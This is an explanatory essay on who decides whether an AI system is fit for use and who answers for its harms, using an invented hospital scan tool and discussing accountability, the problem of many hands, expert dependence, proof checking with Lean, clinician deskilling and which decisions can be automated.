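# Who decides whether an AI system is fit for use, and who answers for it

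## What has to be judged, and who could judge it

Before an organisation relies on an artificial intelligence (AI) system for diagnosis, lending, hiring or other work that affects people's lives, someone has to decide whether the system is fit for that use. If it later does harm, someone has to answer for it. Both tasks have become harder as the software has changed. Older programs followed rules that people wrote, but most current AI systems rely on machine learning, in which a developer trains a model to pick up patterns from a large body of examples. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which proposes law reform in England and Wales, notes that even the people who build these models find it difficult to know why a model produced a particular output.

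In this invented example, a hospital is considering buying an AI tool to flag possible cancers on chest scans. The hospital scans 10,000 people a year, of whom 100 have cancer. In the developer's tests, the tool flagged 90% of scans that showed a cancer and wrongly flagged 5% of those that showed none. If those rates hold at the hospital, the tool will catch 90 cancers a year, miss 10, and raise 495 false alarms (5% of the 9,900 people without cancer). About 15% of its flags will point to a real cancer. Whether the tool is fit for use depends on three things, and it can fail on any one of them.

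### Reliable, lawful, appropriate in context

The rates the developer measured may not hold at the hospital. Suppose the developer tested the tool on images from new scanners, while the hospital's scanners are old and produce grainier pictures, on which the tool catches only 70 cancers in 100. The hospital would miss 30 cancers a year instead of 10, and the doctors would see no warning on the screen. A system is *reliable* when it performs the stated task, on the cases it will meet, with an error rate that people know well enough to act on. This tool may be reliable elsewhere, but it isn't reliable at this hospital, because the doctors don't know how often it misses cancers on their scanners' images.

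Engineers call this mismatch between test data and real data "distribution shift", and it can be hard to hold anyone responsible for it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, imagine a skin-cancer detector that its developers expect to be 94% accurate. If it matches that figure in use, the developers can call every mistake expected. If it falls well short, they may blame a "bug" when the real cause was negligence or a model that performed poorly on new data.

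Suppose the tool works just as well on the old scanners. The hospital is short of radiologists, the doctors who read scans, and plans to let the tool clear normal-looking scans without a doctor seeing them. But the regulator has approved the tool only as an aid to a radiologist. A use is *lawful* when the law that governs this use by this user permits it, and better accuracy would not make the hospital's plan lawful.

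Suppose, finally, that the hospital still has a radiologist read every scan, so that the use is reliable and lawful. The tool still flags 585 people a year who each need a more detailed scan to check for cancer, and the hospital can offer only 300 of these scans. The other 285 people would learn that they might have cancer and get no appointment, and some of them would have it. The hospital might reasonably decide to wait to use the tool until it has paid for more follow-up. A system is *appropriate in context* when its use is justified for the particular purpose, people and stakes, and a reliable and lawful system can still fail that test.

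Each of these judgements calls for different knowledge. A statistician with enough local scans, and the true diagnosis for each, can measure how often the tool errs on the old scanners. It takes a lawyer to know what the regulator's approval covers. The clinic's staff and patients know how long patients already wait and which patients tend not to return for a second appointment, which neither the statistician nor the lawyer is likely to know. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, similarly asks whether a credit score rates risk correctly, whether a lender could defend it in litigation or before some other overseer, and whether the resulting distribution of risk is morally right. He assigns these standards respectively to technical designers, a designated oversight body, and society through its political processes. He also points out that "correct" has two meanings, because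 a system can correctly follow the rules its makers laid down even when those rules are wrong.

The three judgements depend on one another. A statistician can estimate that the tool misses about 10 cancers a year. Whether that is few enough to justify using the tool depends on what happens to those patients and how many cancers the radiologists miss without it.

### What each party knows and controls

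At least seven parties could have a say in the hospital's decision, or in what follows from it.

| Party | What it usually knows | What it usually controls |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: whoever builds the system or substantially modifies it (EU law says "provider") | How it trained and tested the system, and where the system did badly | Design, training data, instructions, updates |
| Deployer: the organisation that puts the system to use in its own work (the hospital) | Its own equipment, staff, patients and waiting lists | Whether to buy, where to use the system, when to stop |
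| Individual expert: the professional who uses or signs off the output (the radiologist) | The field, and the case at hand | Whether to accept a particular output |
| Independent assessor: a person or body outside the developer and deployer that tests or audits the system | Test methods, and how comparable systems perform | Its own findings, seldom the decision |
| Regulator | The rules, and reports from many users | Permission to sell or use, and penalties |
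| Court | The law, and whatever evidence the parties bring, mostly after a harm | Orders to pay or to stop |
| Affected person (the patient) | What an error or a long wait costs them | Little beyond consent, a complaint or a legal claim |

The organization that knows how an AI system was trained is often not the one that controls its use. The hospital can switch the tool off at any time, but it took no part in the training. The developer knows the training data but has no contact with the patients.

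"The developer" may also be several companies. The Law Commission describes a healthcare provider that orders a diagnostic system from a contractor. The contractor obtains a general-purpose model from a second company and adapts it to the diagnostic task, using data that the healthcare provider compiles with help from a specialist data firm. Another company may write the surrounding software. The healthcare provider has the most immediate control because it can stop using the system, but it may have had little influence over the design. The data firm is furthest from the patient but may have shaped the system a great deal. The roles can also overlap. A hospital that retrains the tool on its own scans has substantially modified it, which makes the hospital a developer as well as a deployer.

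### Four terms that come apart

*Accountability* is an actor's duty to explain and justify its decisions to a "forum", such as a regulator or an oversight committee, which can question the actor, pass judgement and possibly impose sanctions. Cooper and colleagues take this idea from the political scientist Mark Bovens. They argue that any claim of accountability has to specify who answers, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. "The hospital is accountable for its AI" specifies who answers but only vaguely for what, and it leaves out to whom and under which circumstances.

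*Moral responsibility* means being a fitting target of blame or praise for an outcome. Philosophers disagree about what it requires, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts share. The person's actions must have had some causal connection to the outcome, she must have been able to know and consider what might follow, and she must have been free to act otherwise. Software complicates all three, especially the knowledge condition, because users see only a small part of what the program does.

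*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and it can fall on a party that did nothing wrong. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains in *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* that, under English law, an employer may have to pay for an employee's negligent use of AI even when the employer is blameless. *Human oversight* is an arrangement in which a person monitors a system and can correct, override or stop it. Giving someone this job does not by itself make them blameworthy for whatever goes wrong.

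Suppose the hospital's tool fails to flag a tumour, the radiologist carelessly passes the scan, and the patient is diagnosed a year late. The radiologist was responsible for checking the tool's results and bears some of the blame. The hospital's medical director is accountable because she approved the purchase and must explain it to the regulator. The hospital may be liable as the radiologist's employer. An engineer at the developer, whose name the patient may never learn, knew that the tool did badly on old scanners and left that out of the instructions. He also deserves blame, perhaps more than anyone else.

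### The problem of many hands

The engineer is easy to blame because we are told in the story what he knew, which we seldom learn in real cases. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) described how many officials contribute in many ways to a government policy, which makes it hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, and Thompson argued that both responses distort the idea of responsibility.

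Thompson (2014) observes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that a leader who publicly "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and that the search for anyone else responsible often stops there. If only the organisation is to blame, all its members are equally guilty or equally excused, whatever each did. In the hospital case, the radiologist can point to the tool, the hospital to the developer's test results, and the developer to the hospital's old scanners. Each would be partly right, which makes the problem hard to solve.

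The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the argument to computing in 1996 and later revisited it with Cooper and colleagues. She found many hands at four levels. Companies make software with no single person in charge of every decision. Separate groups of engineers write separate parts and borrow others from outside. The finished program depends on other programs. It also runs on or alongside hardware, which can be at fault. With the chest-scan tool, a missed tumour might trace back to the training images, borrowed code, the program that passes scans to the tool, or the scanner. Machine learning adds a further layer, because developers often start from a general-purpose model that another company trained, and that model is already the work of many hands. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing such harms as a technical problem that people can work on, and they reject the idea that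 the answer is unknowable.

Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine used in hospitals, massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the investigators Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found several causes, including software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. Any one of these failings might not have been fatal without the others, and Leveson and Turner concluded that it was hard to blame a single person.

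Kroll describes a case where it may not have mattered very much that no individual could be singled out. In 1996 a software fault destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket about 37 seconds into its flight, with direct losses of about $370 million. Programmers, test engineers and project managers could each have exposed the fault, and nobody in particular took the blame. Kroll does not think this was necessarily a failure of accountability, because the European Space Agency was clearly responsible and was able to fault its whole development organisation in ways that changed engineering practice. Thompson would want individuals named, because he thinks an inquiry that names no one leaves reformers unable to tell which jobs to redesign. His example is the official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which described management failures in the passive voice, so readers could not tell who had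 failed to share information.

Thompson's remedy has two parts, and both apply to AI. The first is to describe the failure narrowly. "Who decided not to test the tool on the old scanners?" probably has a good answer, even though "Who caused the late diagnosis?" may not. The second is to name overseers in advance, with the specific job of watching how the organisation works and changing it, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect that job. Thompson admits that this increases the number of people involved, though their duties are better defined. The remedy also depends on records. The Alan Turing Institute's *Accountability in AI*, a guide for project teams, recommends logging who took part in each design choice and why, while the system is being built.

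Some philosophers think that, even with better records and clearer roles, no human can fairly be held responsible for certain harms caused by machines. They call this a *responsibility gap*.

### Why the machine cannot answer for itself

People who can pass responsibility to one another can also all pass it to the computer. A training slide attributed to IBM and dated 1979 is often quoted against this. It reads "A computer can never be held accountable", followed by the conclusion that a computer must therefore never make a management decision.

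The slide's origin is uncertain. Willison (2025), who collected the evidence in *A computer can never be held accountable*, believes that the image first appeared online in February 2017, when a Twitter user posted it and gave its source as internal IBM training from 1979. The same user later wrote that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding it, though branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archive. The slide may well be genuine, but its date and source rest on one person's word. People still cite it as settled fact, as the law firm Baker Botts does in *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*.

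Masley disputes the slide in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*. He argues that we hold computers to far higher standards than people, and can monitor and correct them much more easily. Computers don't face social punishment, but in his view such punishment is only a means to an end. He has a point about correction, but somebody still has to withdraw a faulty scan tool from the hospital and explain the fault to a regulator. Accountability is about who has a duty to do those things.

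The law currently leads to the same answer for a different reason. AI systems have no legal personality, so they cannot hold legal duties and nobody can sue or prosecute them. The Law Commission concludes that it is necessary to find a person or an organisation to hold accountable instead. According to the law firm Freshfields, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement by legal experts published in final form in July 2026, starts from the same premise. Parliament could in principle change this. The Law Commission raises legal personality for AI as a "potentially radical" reform, but adds that current systems may not be advanced enough to warrant it.

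Air Canada tried the argument anyway after its customer-service chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. It told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but the tribunal rejected this in 2024 and held the airline responsible. In California, a law in force since 1 January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. As Baker Botts stresses, defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it. The California law also differs from the slide in that it lets companies leave the decision to software, though they remain answerable for it.

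## Why some human must remain able to judge, however capable the model

OpenAI has published ten mathematical results whose arguments one of its models generated. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company says that its own people "take responsibility" for the correctness of the proofs. Anyone who makes such a promise needs grounds for it. As models improve, it becomes tempting to let a model supply the grounds too, but there is a short argument that this cannot go all the way:

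1. Relying on an AI system is a choice that some person or organisation makes.
2. A justified choice needs good grounds for trusting the system.
3. The system's own assurance that it is right is not an independent ground.
4. If a second system checks the first, the same question arises about the second.
5. A chain of checks has to end somewhere, and it can only end with people who can assess the grounds for themselves.

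If all five premises hold, nobody can be justified in relying on AI systems unless some people remain able to assess the grounds for trusting them. Philosophers call this a regress argument, because each answer raises the original question again.

The first premise holds even when nobody remembers choosing. If a supplier switches on a scan-reading feature in a routine update and the hospital's staff start using it, the hospital has chosen to rely on it by leaving it on. The third premise needs a little more care, because the hospital's hypothetical tool might print "97% certain" beside a flag. That number comes from the same training as the flag, so both can be wrong on grainy images from old scanners. The number becomes useful once someone has collected a few thousand flags marked "97% certain" and found that about 97% of them pointed to a real cancer, but by then the hospital is trusting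 a comparison that people made.

The fifth premise is the weakest, because it isn't obvious that a chain of checks has to end with people. The chain does have to end, since nobody can run infinitely many checks, and two systems checked only by each other give us no grounds for trusting either. But it might end with a long record of right answers or a mathematical proof.

### Depending on experts one cannot check

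People relied on things they couldn't check long before AI. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that it is often rational to believe a claim without evidence for it. A layman may instead have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe the claim. For example, a patient who has never read a study of her medicine may still have good reasons to think her doctor knows what the studies found. Her reasons concern the doctor's competence and add nothing to the evidence about the medicine. For this reason, Hardwig argued, a chain of people who take one another's word is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence.

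He also thought that a layman who cannot follow the expert's reasoning should usually not make up his own mind. Someone who reads a little about his illness and then diagnoses himself will probably do worse than someone who defers to a doctor.

Experts are in the same position for most of what they use. Hardwig's example is a physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and one of the five groups that analysed it spent about 60 more. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in their own article. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the group knows it and no single member does.

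Hardwig's account rules out a strong reading of the regress argument. A radiologist who cannot explain how the scan tool works can still rely on it rationally, as long as someone along the chain has examined the evidence. An AI system might even take the place of Hardwig's expert, but the layman would then need good reasons from a source other than the system to believe that it is competent.

Hardwig allowed an exception to deference: a layman can reasonably refuse to believe an expert on the grounds that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter less among fellow experts, who can test the arguments for themselves and will sooner or later catch a dishonest colleague. If nobody outside the developer could test an AI system's work, everyone outside would be a layman, and none of them could catch dishonesty this way.

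### Choosing between experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered five signs a novice could use to choose between experts who disagree: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. He had human experts in mind, and some of the signs work much worse for AI.

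Arguments are probably the worst evidence for judging a model. A novice can rarely judge an expert's premises, but Goldman thought she might learn something from how well the expert answers objections. A language model can answer an objection fluently whether or not the answer is right. A serious argument from a model may also be unreadable. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes how a senior colleague of the writer tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

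Agreement among experts is added evidence only when they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. Agreement from a thousand such followers gives no more evidence than the guru's word alone. The same is true of copies of one model, and may be nearly true of two products that different companies built on the same general-purpose model.

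Credentials carry over partly from people to AI systems. A regulator's approval or a good test score is a kind of credential, but it applies to a particular version of the system and a particular use. Patients can also infer from a medical degree something about how a doctor will handle problems that were not in the exam. It is much less clear how a model with the same exam score would handle them.

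An outsider can easily look into the interests involved. Although a program has no career to protect, its developer has something to sell. Information Age points out that impressive mathematics could help OpenAI ahead of its planned stock-market launch. That is a good reason to want outside checks, but it doesn't show whether a given proof is right.

The track record is the best sign. Someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse arrives when the astronomer predicted. AI systems are also much easier to test than people. The hospital could run its tool overnight on 5,000 old scans with known diagnoses, but few radiologists would agree to take the same test.

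### Whether a track record is enough

If track records work so well, perhaps nobody needs to be able to judge anything else. In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security expert Schneier (2025) writes that if an AI were "demonstrably better" than a human at diagnosing cancer, you would choose the AI "in a second". He leaves conflicts between values to people, but expects the best AI eventually to beat both humans and human-AI teams on questions of fact. His example is chess, where a good player with a good computer could for a while beat either one alone, but the computer now does best alone.

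Schneier is right that nobody has to understand how a tool finds tumours before relying on it, but somebody has to show that it works. That is harder in medicine than in chess, because a medical tool's track record depends on expert judgements. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can see who won, so confirming that a program is strong doesn't take a grandmaster. To find out whether a shadow on a scan was cancer, a hospital needs a biopsy and a pathologist who can read it. To find the cancers that the tool missed, the hospital has to wait until patients fall ill or ask experts to reread the scans.

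The record also covers only past cases, and the error rates may change when the hospital replaces its scanners. The hospital can then retest the tool, but it will again need people who can tell which scans show cancer.

How much expertise people need to keep depends on how easily a non-expert can see the results. A town could rely on an AI weather forecast without a meteorologist, because everyone can see whether it rained. But it would need engineers to check an AI-designed bridge, because a bad design might take decades to fail.

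People also accept more on trust when less can go wrong. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports on a discussion among 22 software practitioners and researchers. They broadly agreed that they could accept a low-stakes AI proposal without fully understanding it, but that high-stakes proposals needed thorough checking. One participant would accept a proposal without fully understanding it if they could estimate that its "blast radius" was limited. This is a sensible rule, although someone has to know the system well enough to make the estimate. The evidence is also limited to one 90-minute conference discussion, which didn't test whether the participants' estimates were any good.

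### AI that checks AI

AI may check AI better than people can, because people get tired and cannot read a million lines of code. One participant in the same discussion already passes requirements between several models to "watch them insult each other".

A second system helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the invented hospital, only 90 of the tool's 585 flags a year, or about 15%, point to a real cancer. Suppose the hospital buys a second tool with the same error rates and runs it on the flagged scans. If the second tool's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it will flag 81 of the 90 cancers (90%) and about 25 of the 495 false alarms (5%). Of the 106 scans that both tools flag, about 77% will show cancer. If the second tool is a copy of the first, it will flag all 585 scans again, and the share will still be about 15%.

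Goldman explained the difference with a ratio. Applied to the hospital, it compares how likely the second tool is to agree with the first when the first is right and when the first is wrong:

P(second flags | first flagged, cancer) / P(second flags | first flagged, no cancer)

The ratio for the unrelated tool is 0.90/0.05, or 18, so each shared flag is strong evidence. For the copy it is 1/1, so agreement adds no evidence. Most real pairs of systems will fall in between. To find out where its own pair falls, the hospital has to count how often both tools are wrong on the same scans, using scans with known diagnoses. It can't find this out by asking either tool. A claim that an AI checker is better than a human one needs the same kind of test.

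Two systems can also disagree. When the Information Age writer asked ChatGPT about OpenAI's new mathematical results, it described at least one of the most prominent as "a serious hallucination", though another OpenAI model had produced it. A reader who could not judge the mathematics would have had no good way to decide which model was right.

AI can take over much of the checking, and people may need to examine only a sample of its work. But they still have to choose the sample and know the right answers.

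### Proofs that no human can read

Mathematics is a harder case for the regress argument, because computers can now check proofs that are far too long for anyone to read. Most of this work uses Lean, a programming language in which a mathematician or a model writes out a claim and every step of its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and the steps before it. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, lecture notes for a course at MIT, describe the kernel as a trusted program that checks untrusted proofs. The check works the same way even if the proof's author is careless, dishonest or a machine.

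Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, still had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin used Lean to verify the proof with only minor corrections, though they did not fully understand it.

Many, but not all, of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with Lean proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's warning that some results without a Lean proof could contain problems. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the revisions dealt with problems in proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. A Lean check would catch a faulty step in a proof, but not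 a wrong citation or a statement that differs from the one the mathematician wanted to prove.

It is easy to prove the wrong statement by accident. A mathematician might want to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous unsolved problem, but mistakenly write code that covers only even numbers both above 2 and below 2. No such numbers exist, so the statement is trivially true and Lean will accept a proof of it, even though the proof does nothing to solve the original problem.

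Mathematicians took this risk seriously in November 2026, when a much bigger result appeared. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude, and the proof was about 17 million lines of Lean long. A day later, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct.

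Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof if set theory is sound. The communities ran all the checkers on an inert copy, so any malicious code in the original could not interfere. Two separate tools also confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted.

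Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Before awarding its $1 million prize for a solution, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Alpöge himself does not yet understand all the arguments in the proof. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has since compressed the proof, but it still runs to about 76,000 lines.

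This case weakens the fourth premise. Checking Claude with Lean requires people to trust Lean, but that is a much smaller demand than trusting Claude. Instead of 17 million lines, they have to trust a small kernel, which they can compare with rival versions, and one statement, which they can read. The two systems are also unlikely to make the same mistakes. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that models such as Claude are statistical, while Lean's checker follows strict rules.

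The chain still ended with people. Some wrote the checkers, and others had to know enough number theory to confirm that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis. None of them had to follow the proof. The fifth premise still holds in this narrower form: people must be able to judge the grounds for trusting a result, which can take much less than being able to produce or follow it.

Mathematicians also want more from a proof than a guarantee that it is correct. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project since 2024 to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Claude agents wrote one in eleven days, and it runs to 13 million lines. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard compiled the code and checked it himself, and that he said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

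Few decisions outside mathematics can work this way. Lean needs an exact statement of what has to be true, and nobody can write one for "this scan shows cancer".

### Who has to be able to judge

The claim that humans must remain able to judge could mean that every user must be able to, that every organisation must, or only that someone in society must. If every user had to be able to judge, almost nobody could use a scan tool, a proof checker or a medicine. Hardwig's argument shows why this requirement is too strict. Requiring the ability of every organisation would still exclude a small clinic with no statistician.

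The regress argument supports only the claim about society, but that claim requires more than one expert, because a layman cannot tell whether a single expert is biased. There must be several who can check one another, and some must be independent of the developer. They must also have tested the tool on images like the hospital's own. The hospital doesn't need to employ them, but it must be able to find them and know which questions to ask.

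There may be other reasons to want more than this. For example, a radiologist who can read scans unaided may catch a mistake that national testing would never reveal, provided she doesn't simply accept the tool's output. But this argument concerns safety in individual cases, and it depends on how well human review works in practice.

Even if society needs only some people who can judge AI systems, everyone has a stake in what happens to ordinary practitioners. The pathologists and radiologists who supply the correct diagnoses used to test an AI system learned their skill on thousands of routine cases. If AI takes over routine cases everywhere, eventually nobody will have the skill to supply those diagnoses.

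### How the ability is lost

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mainly with industrial plants in mind. An operator who used to control the plant by hand now watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails. His skills fade without use, but he may need more skill than before, because something has usually gone wrong by the time he steps in. Bainbridge also noted that the operators of the first automated plants had learned their skills on manual ones, and that later generations would lack that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely practise.

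The best direct evidence that AI has this effect on doctors comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. A higher rate means fewer later cancers and deaths. AI tools now mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

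Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had introduced such a tool (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). They looked only at examinations that doctors carried out without it, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that across 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors, the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

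That is a large fall in a short time, but the study cannot show that the AI tool caused it. The researchers did not assign examinations at random, so the patients examined without the tool may have been different after its introduction, and the season or some other change at the centres may have contributed. Even if the tool was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any knowledge. They may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and looked less carefully when there was none. That habit would probably be easier to reverse than a lost skill. The study also provides little evidence about trainees, who might never acquire the skill.

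The review's search found no other study that had measured the effect directly. A later prospective trial by Norwegian researchers, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested whether doctors with different levels of experience learn from the tool or lose skill. It measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, as a stand-in for the adenoma rate. The researchers described the evidence on both learning and loss of skill as scarce.

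A hospital has to weigh any loss of skill against the tool's benefit while it is in use. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of the 400 patients examined with AI and 46.6% of the 395 examined without it. The Danish and Polish patients were not comparable, so nobody can subtract one result from the other. But a patient whose doctor is using the tool could well be better off even if the doctor's unaided skill has declined.

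The loss of unaided skill matters more for judging the tool. Researchers usually test such tools by comparing doctors who use them with doctors who don't. If exposure to AI makes doctors worse at working without it, the gap will widen and the tool will seem to have improved when it hasn't.

### Keeping the skill

The most obvious remedy is regular practice without the tool. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or train on a simulator if that was impractical. In the discussion that van Heesch and colleagues ran, some participants kept certain tasks away from AI because they feared losing the skill. Another asked, "Why would I do something that the thing can do itself?", and the group never settled the question. It may well be rational for an individual to stop practising, but the harm falls mostly on whoever later needs someone who can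 judge, so an organisation probably has to require the practice and pay for the time.

Practising without the tool can also harm patients, if a doctor misses a cancer that the tool would have caught. Hospitals can avoid this fairly easily in radiology by having radiologists record their own reading of a scan before the tool's flags appear, so that they get the practice and the patient still benefits from the tool. This is harder in colonoscopy, because the tool works during the examination itself. Doctors could instead practise on recorded videos in which other experts have already identified the growths.

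Training has to come early enough to build a skill worth keeping. A hospital could require trainee radiologists to reach a set standard on unaided reading before they start using the tool. Teaching them how the tool fails is also useful, and the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum on the safe and effective use of AI. But trainees who know that a tool does badly on grainy images still need to be able to read those images themselves.

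Rotation keeps the ability to judge from ending up with one or two people who may retire or leave. Radiologists could take turns on the panel that decides the true diagnosis for test scans, which is where the hospital most needs independent judgement. The research offers little guidance on how much practice is enough, so the hospital would have to test its own radiologists. Once a year, it could ask them to read old scans with known diagnoses without using AI. If their results were getting worse, they would need more practice without the tool.

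## Which judgements can be handed to a machine

A hospital that keeps its radiologists in practice still has to decide which of their tasks to give to the scan tool. It hands a judgement over when the tool's output takes effect without anyone looking at the individual case. Five questions, asked in order, help to decide whether that is acceptable:

1. Can someone check the output?
2. Can someone undo an error?
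3. Do people agree on what a correct output would be?
4. Does the law give the decision to a particular person?
5. Does anyone have a right to reasons?

Better software can make outputs easier to check, and better records can help settle what counts as correct. Neither changes who has the legal power to decide or who has a right to reasons, so even a machine that never erred could fail the test. A machine that fails can usually still be given a smaller role, such as collecting the facts or recommending an outcome.

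Checking helps most when it takes less work than doing the task again. Anyone can check a sum quickly, but a legal opinion can take nearly as long to check as to write. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for the Polish body that hears appeals about public contracts. Experienced members of that body marked the answers, found "cardinal errors" of legal logic, and warned that the text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Marks given by another language model differed substantially from theirs. Newer models would probably do better on the exam, but a reader in a hurry would still struggle to tell a good opinion from a bad one.

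An error matters less if someone can correct it in time. A shop can refund a wrong charge, but nobody can undo a strike by an autonomous weapon.

A machine will give an answer whether or not a correct one exists, so it is easy to overlook whether one does. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems advised on whether a company should break a contract if it could earn more by doing so, even after fully compensating the other side. The experiment collected 158,388 pieces of advice. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Lawyers and economists have argued about this question for decades, so no accuracy test can show which model is better, and a company that chooses one of them for contract advice is also choosing a view of what contracts are for.

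### Scans, benefits and sentences

The test gives quite different results for three decisions that people have proposed to automate.

| Question | Sorting scans by urgency | Refusing a welfare benefit | Sentencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone check the output? | Yes, when a radiologist reads the scan | Easily for sums and dates, less easily for someone's circumstances | Only by considering the whole case again |
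| Can someone undo an error? | Yes, if the queue moves quickly | Partly | Not the time already served |
| Do people agree on what is correct? | Mostly | For fixed rules, yes | Only within broad limits |
| Does the law give the decision to a particular person? | Usually not | It depends on the statute | Yes, to a judge |
| Does anyone have a right to reasons? | Rarely | Usually | Yes |

The invented hospital could let its tool move flagged scans to the front of the queue, while a radiologist still reads every scan. The 10 cancers a year that the tool misses would then wait longer. That delay will rarely matter if the whole queue takes three days, but if it takes three months, the hospital has handed the same software a much more serious decision. The tool also looks only for cancer, so a scan that shows a collapsed lung, which may need treatment within hours, could go to the back. The hospital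 can reduce both risks by setting a maximum wait and letting staff move a patient forward.

Refusing a benefit can be a simple calculation or a difficult judgement. In Britain, people with more than £16,000 in savings cannot usually get Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. A computer can apply that rule, and the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for operating it. But a claimant who misses an appointment can lose money unless she had a good reason, and nobody can list every good reason in advance. Wrongful refusals are also hard to repair fully, because a back payment does not restore a home lost over unpaid rent. An agency could let the computer approve claims and send every proposed refusal to an official. That would protect claimants from most of the harm, as long as the agency didn't later demand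 the money back from people the computer had approved by mistake.

Sentencing is the least suitable of these judgements to hand to a machine. Two judges can agree on every fact and still choose different sentences, because one puts more weight on deterrence and the other on the offender's chances of reform. An appeal court can shorten a sentence but cannot give back the months already spent in prison. In England and Wales, the court must also explain its reasons to the offender in open court. A machine could still help by working out the range that the sentencing guidelines allow or by finding similar cases.

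### What a reviewer is worth

When the test gives a mixed answer, an organisation may let the machine decide and pay a person to review each decision. The American judge Richard Posner, in a passage that Hasday (2025) quotes, described the economic aim of legal procedure as minimising the cost of wrong decisions plus the cost of running the system. The same reasoning gives a simple rule for review. Let p be the machine's error rate, L the loss from each error, d the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and c the cost of reviewing one case. Review pays when

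p × d × L > c

Suppose, with invented figures, that a benefits agency uses a system that errs in 2% of cases, that each error costs £5,000, and that a review costs £20. Without review, errors cost an average of £100 a case. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors saves £60 a case, or £40 after the cost of the review. A reviewer who catches 10% saves only £10, so the agency loses £10 on every case she reviews. She would have to catch 20% for the agency to break even, and the agency has to measure her catch rate to know whether she does.

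Review also becomes harder to justify as the machine improves. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, even the reviewer who catches 60% of errors saves only £15 a case.

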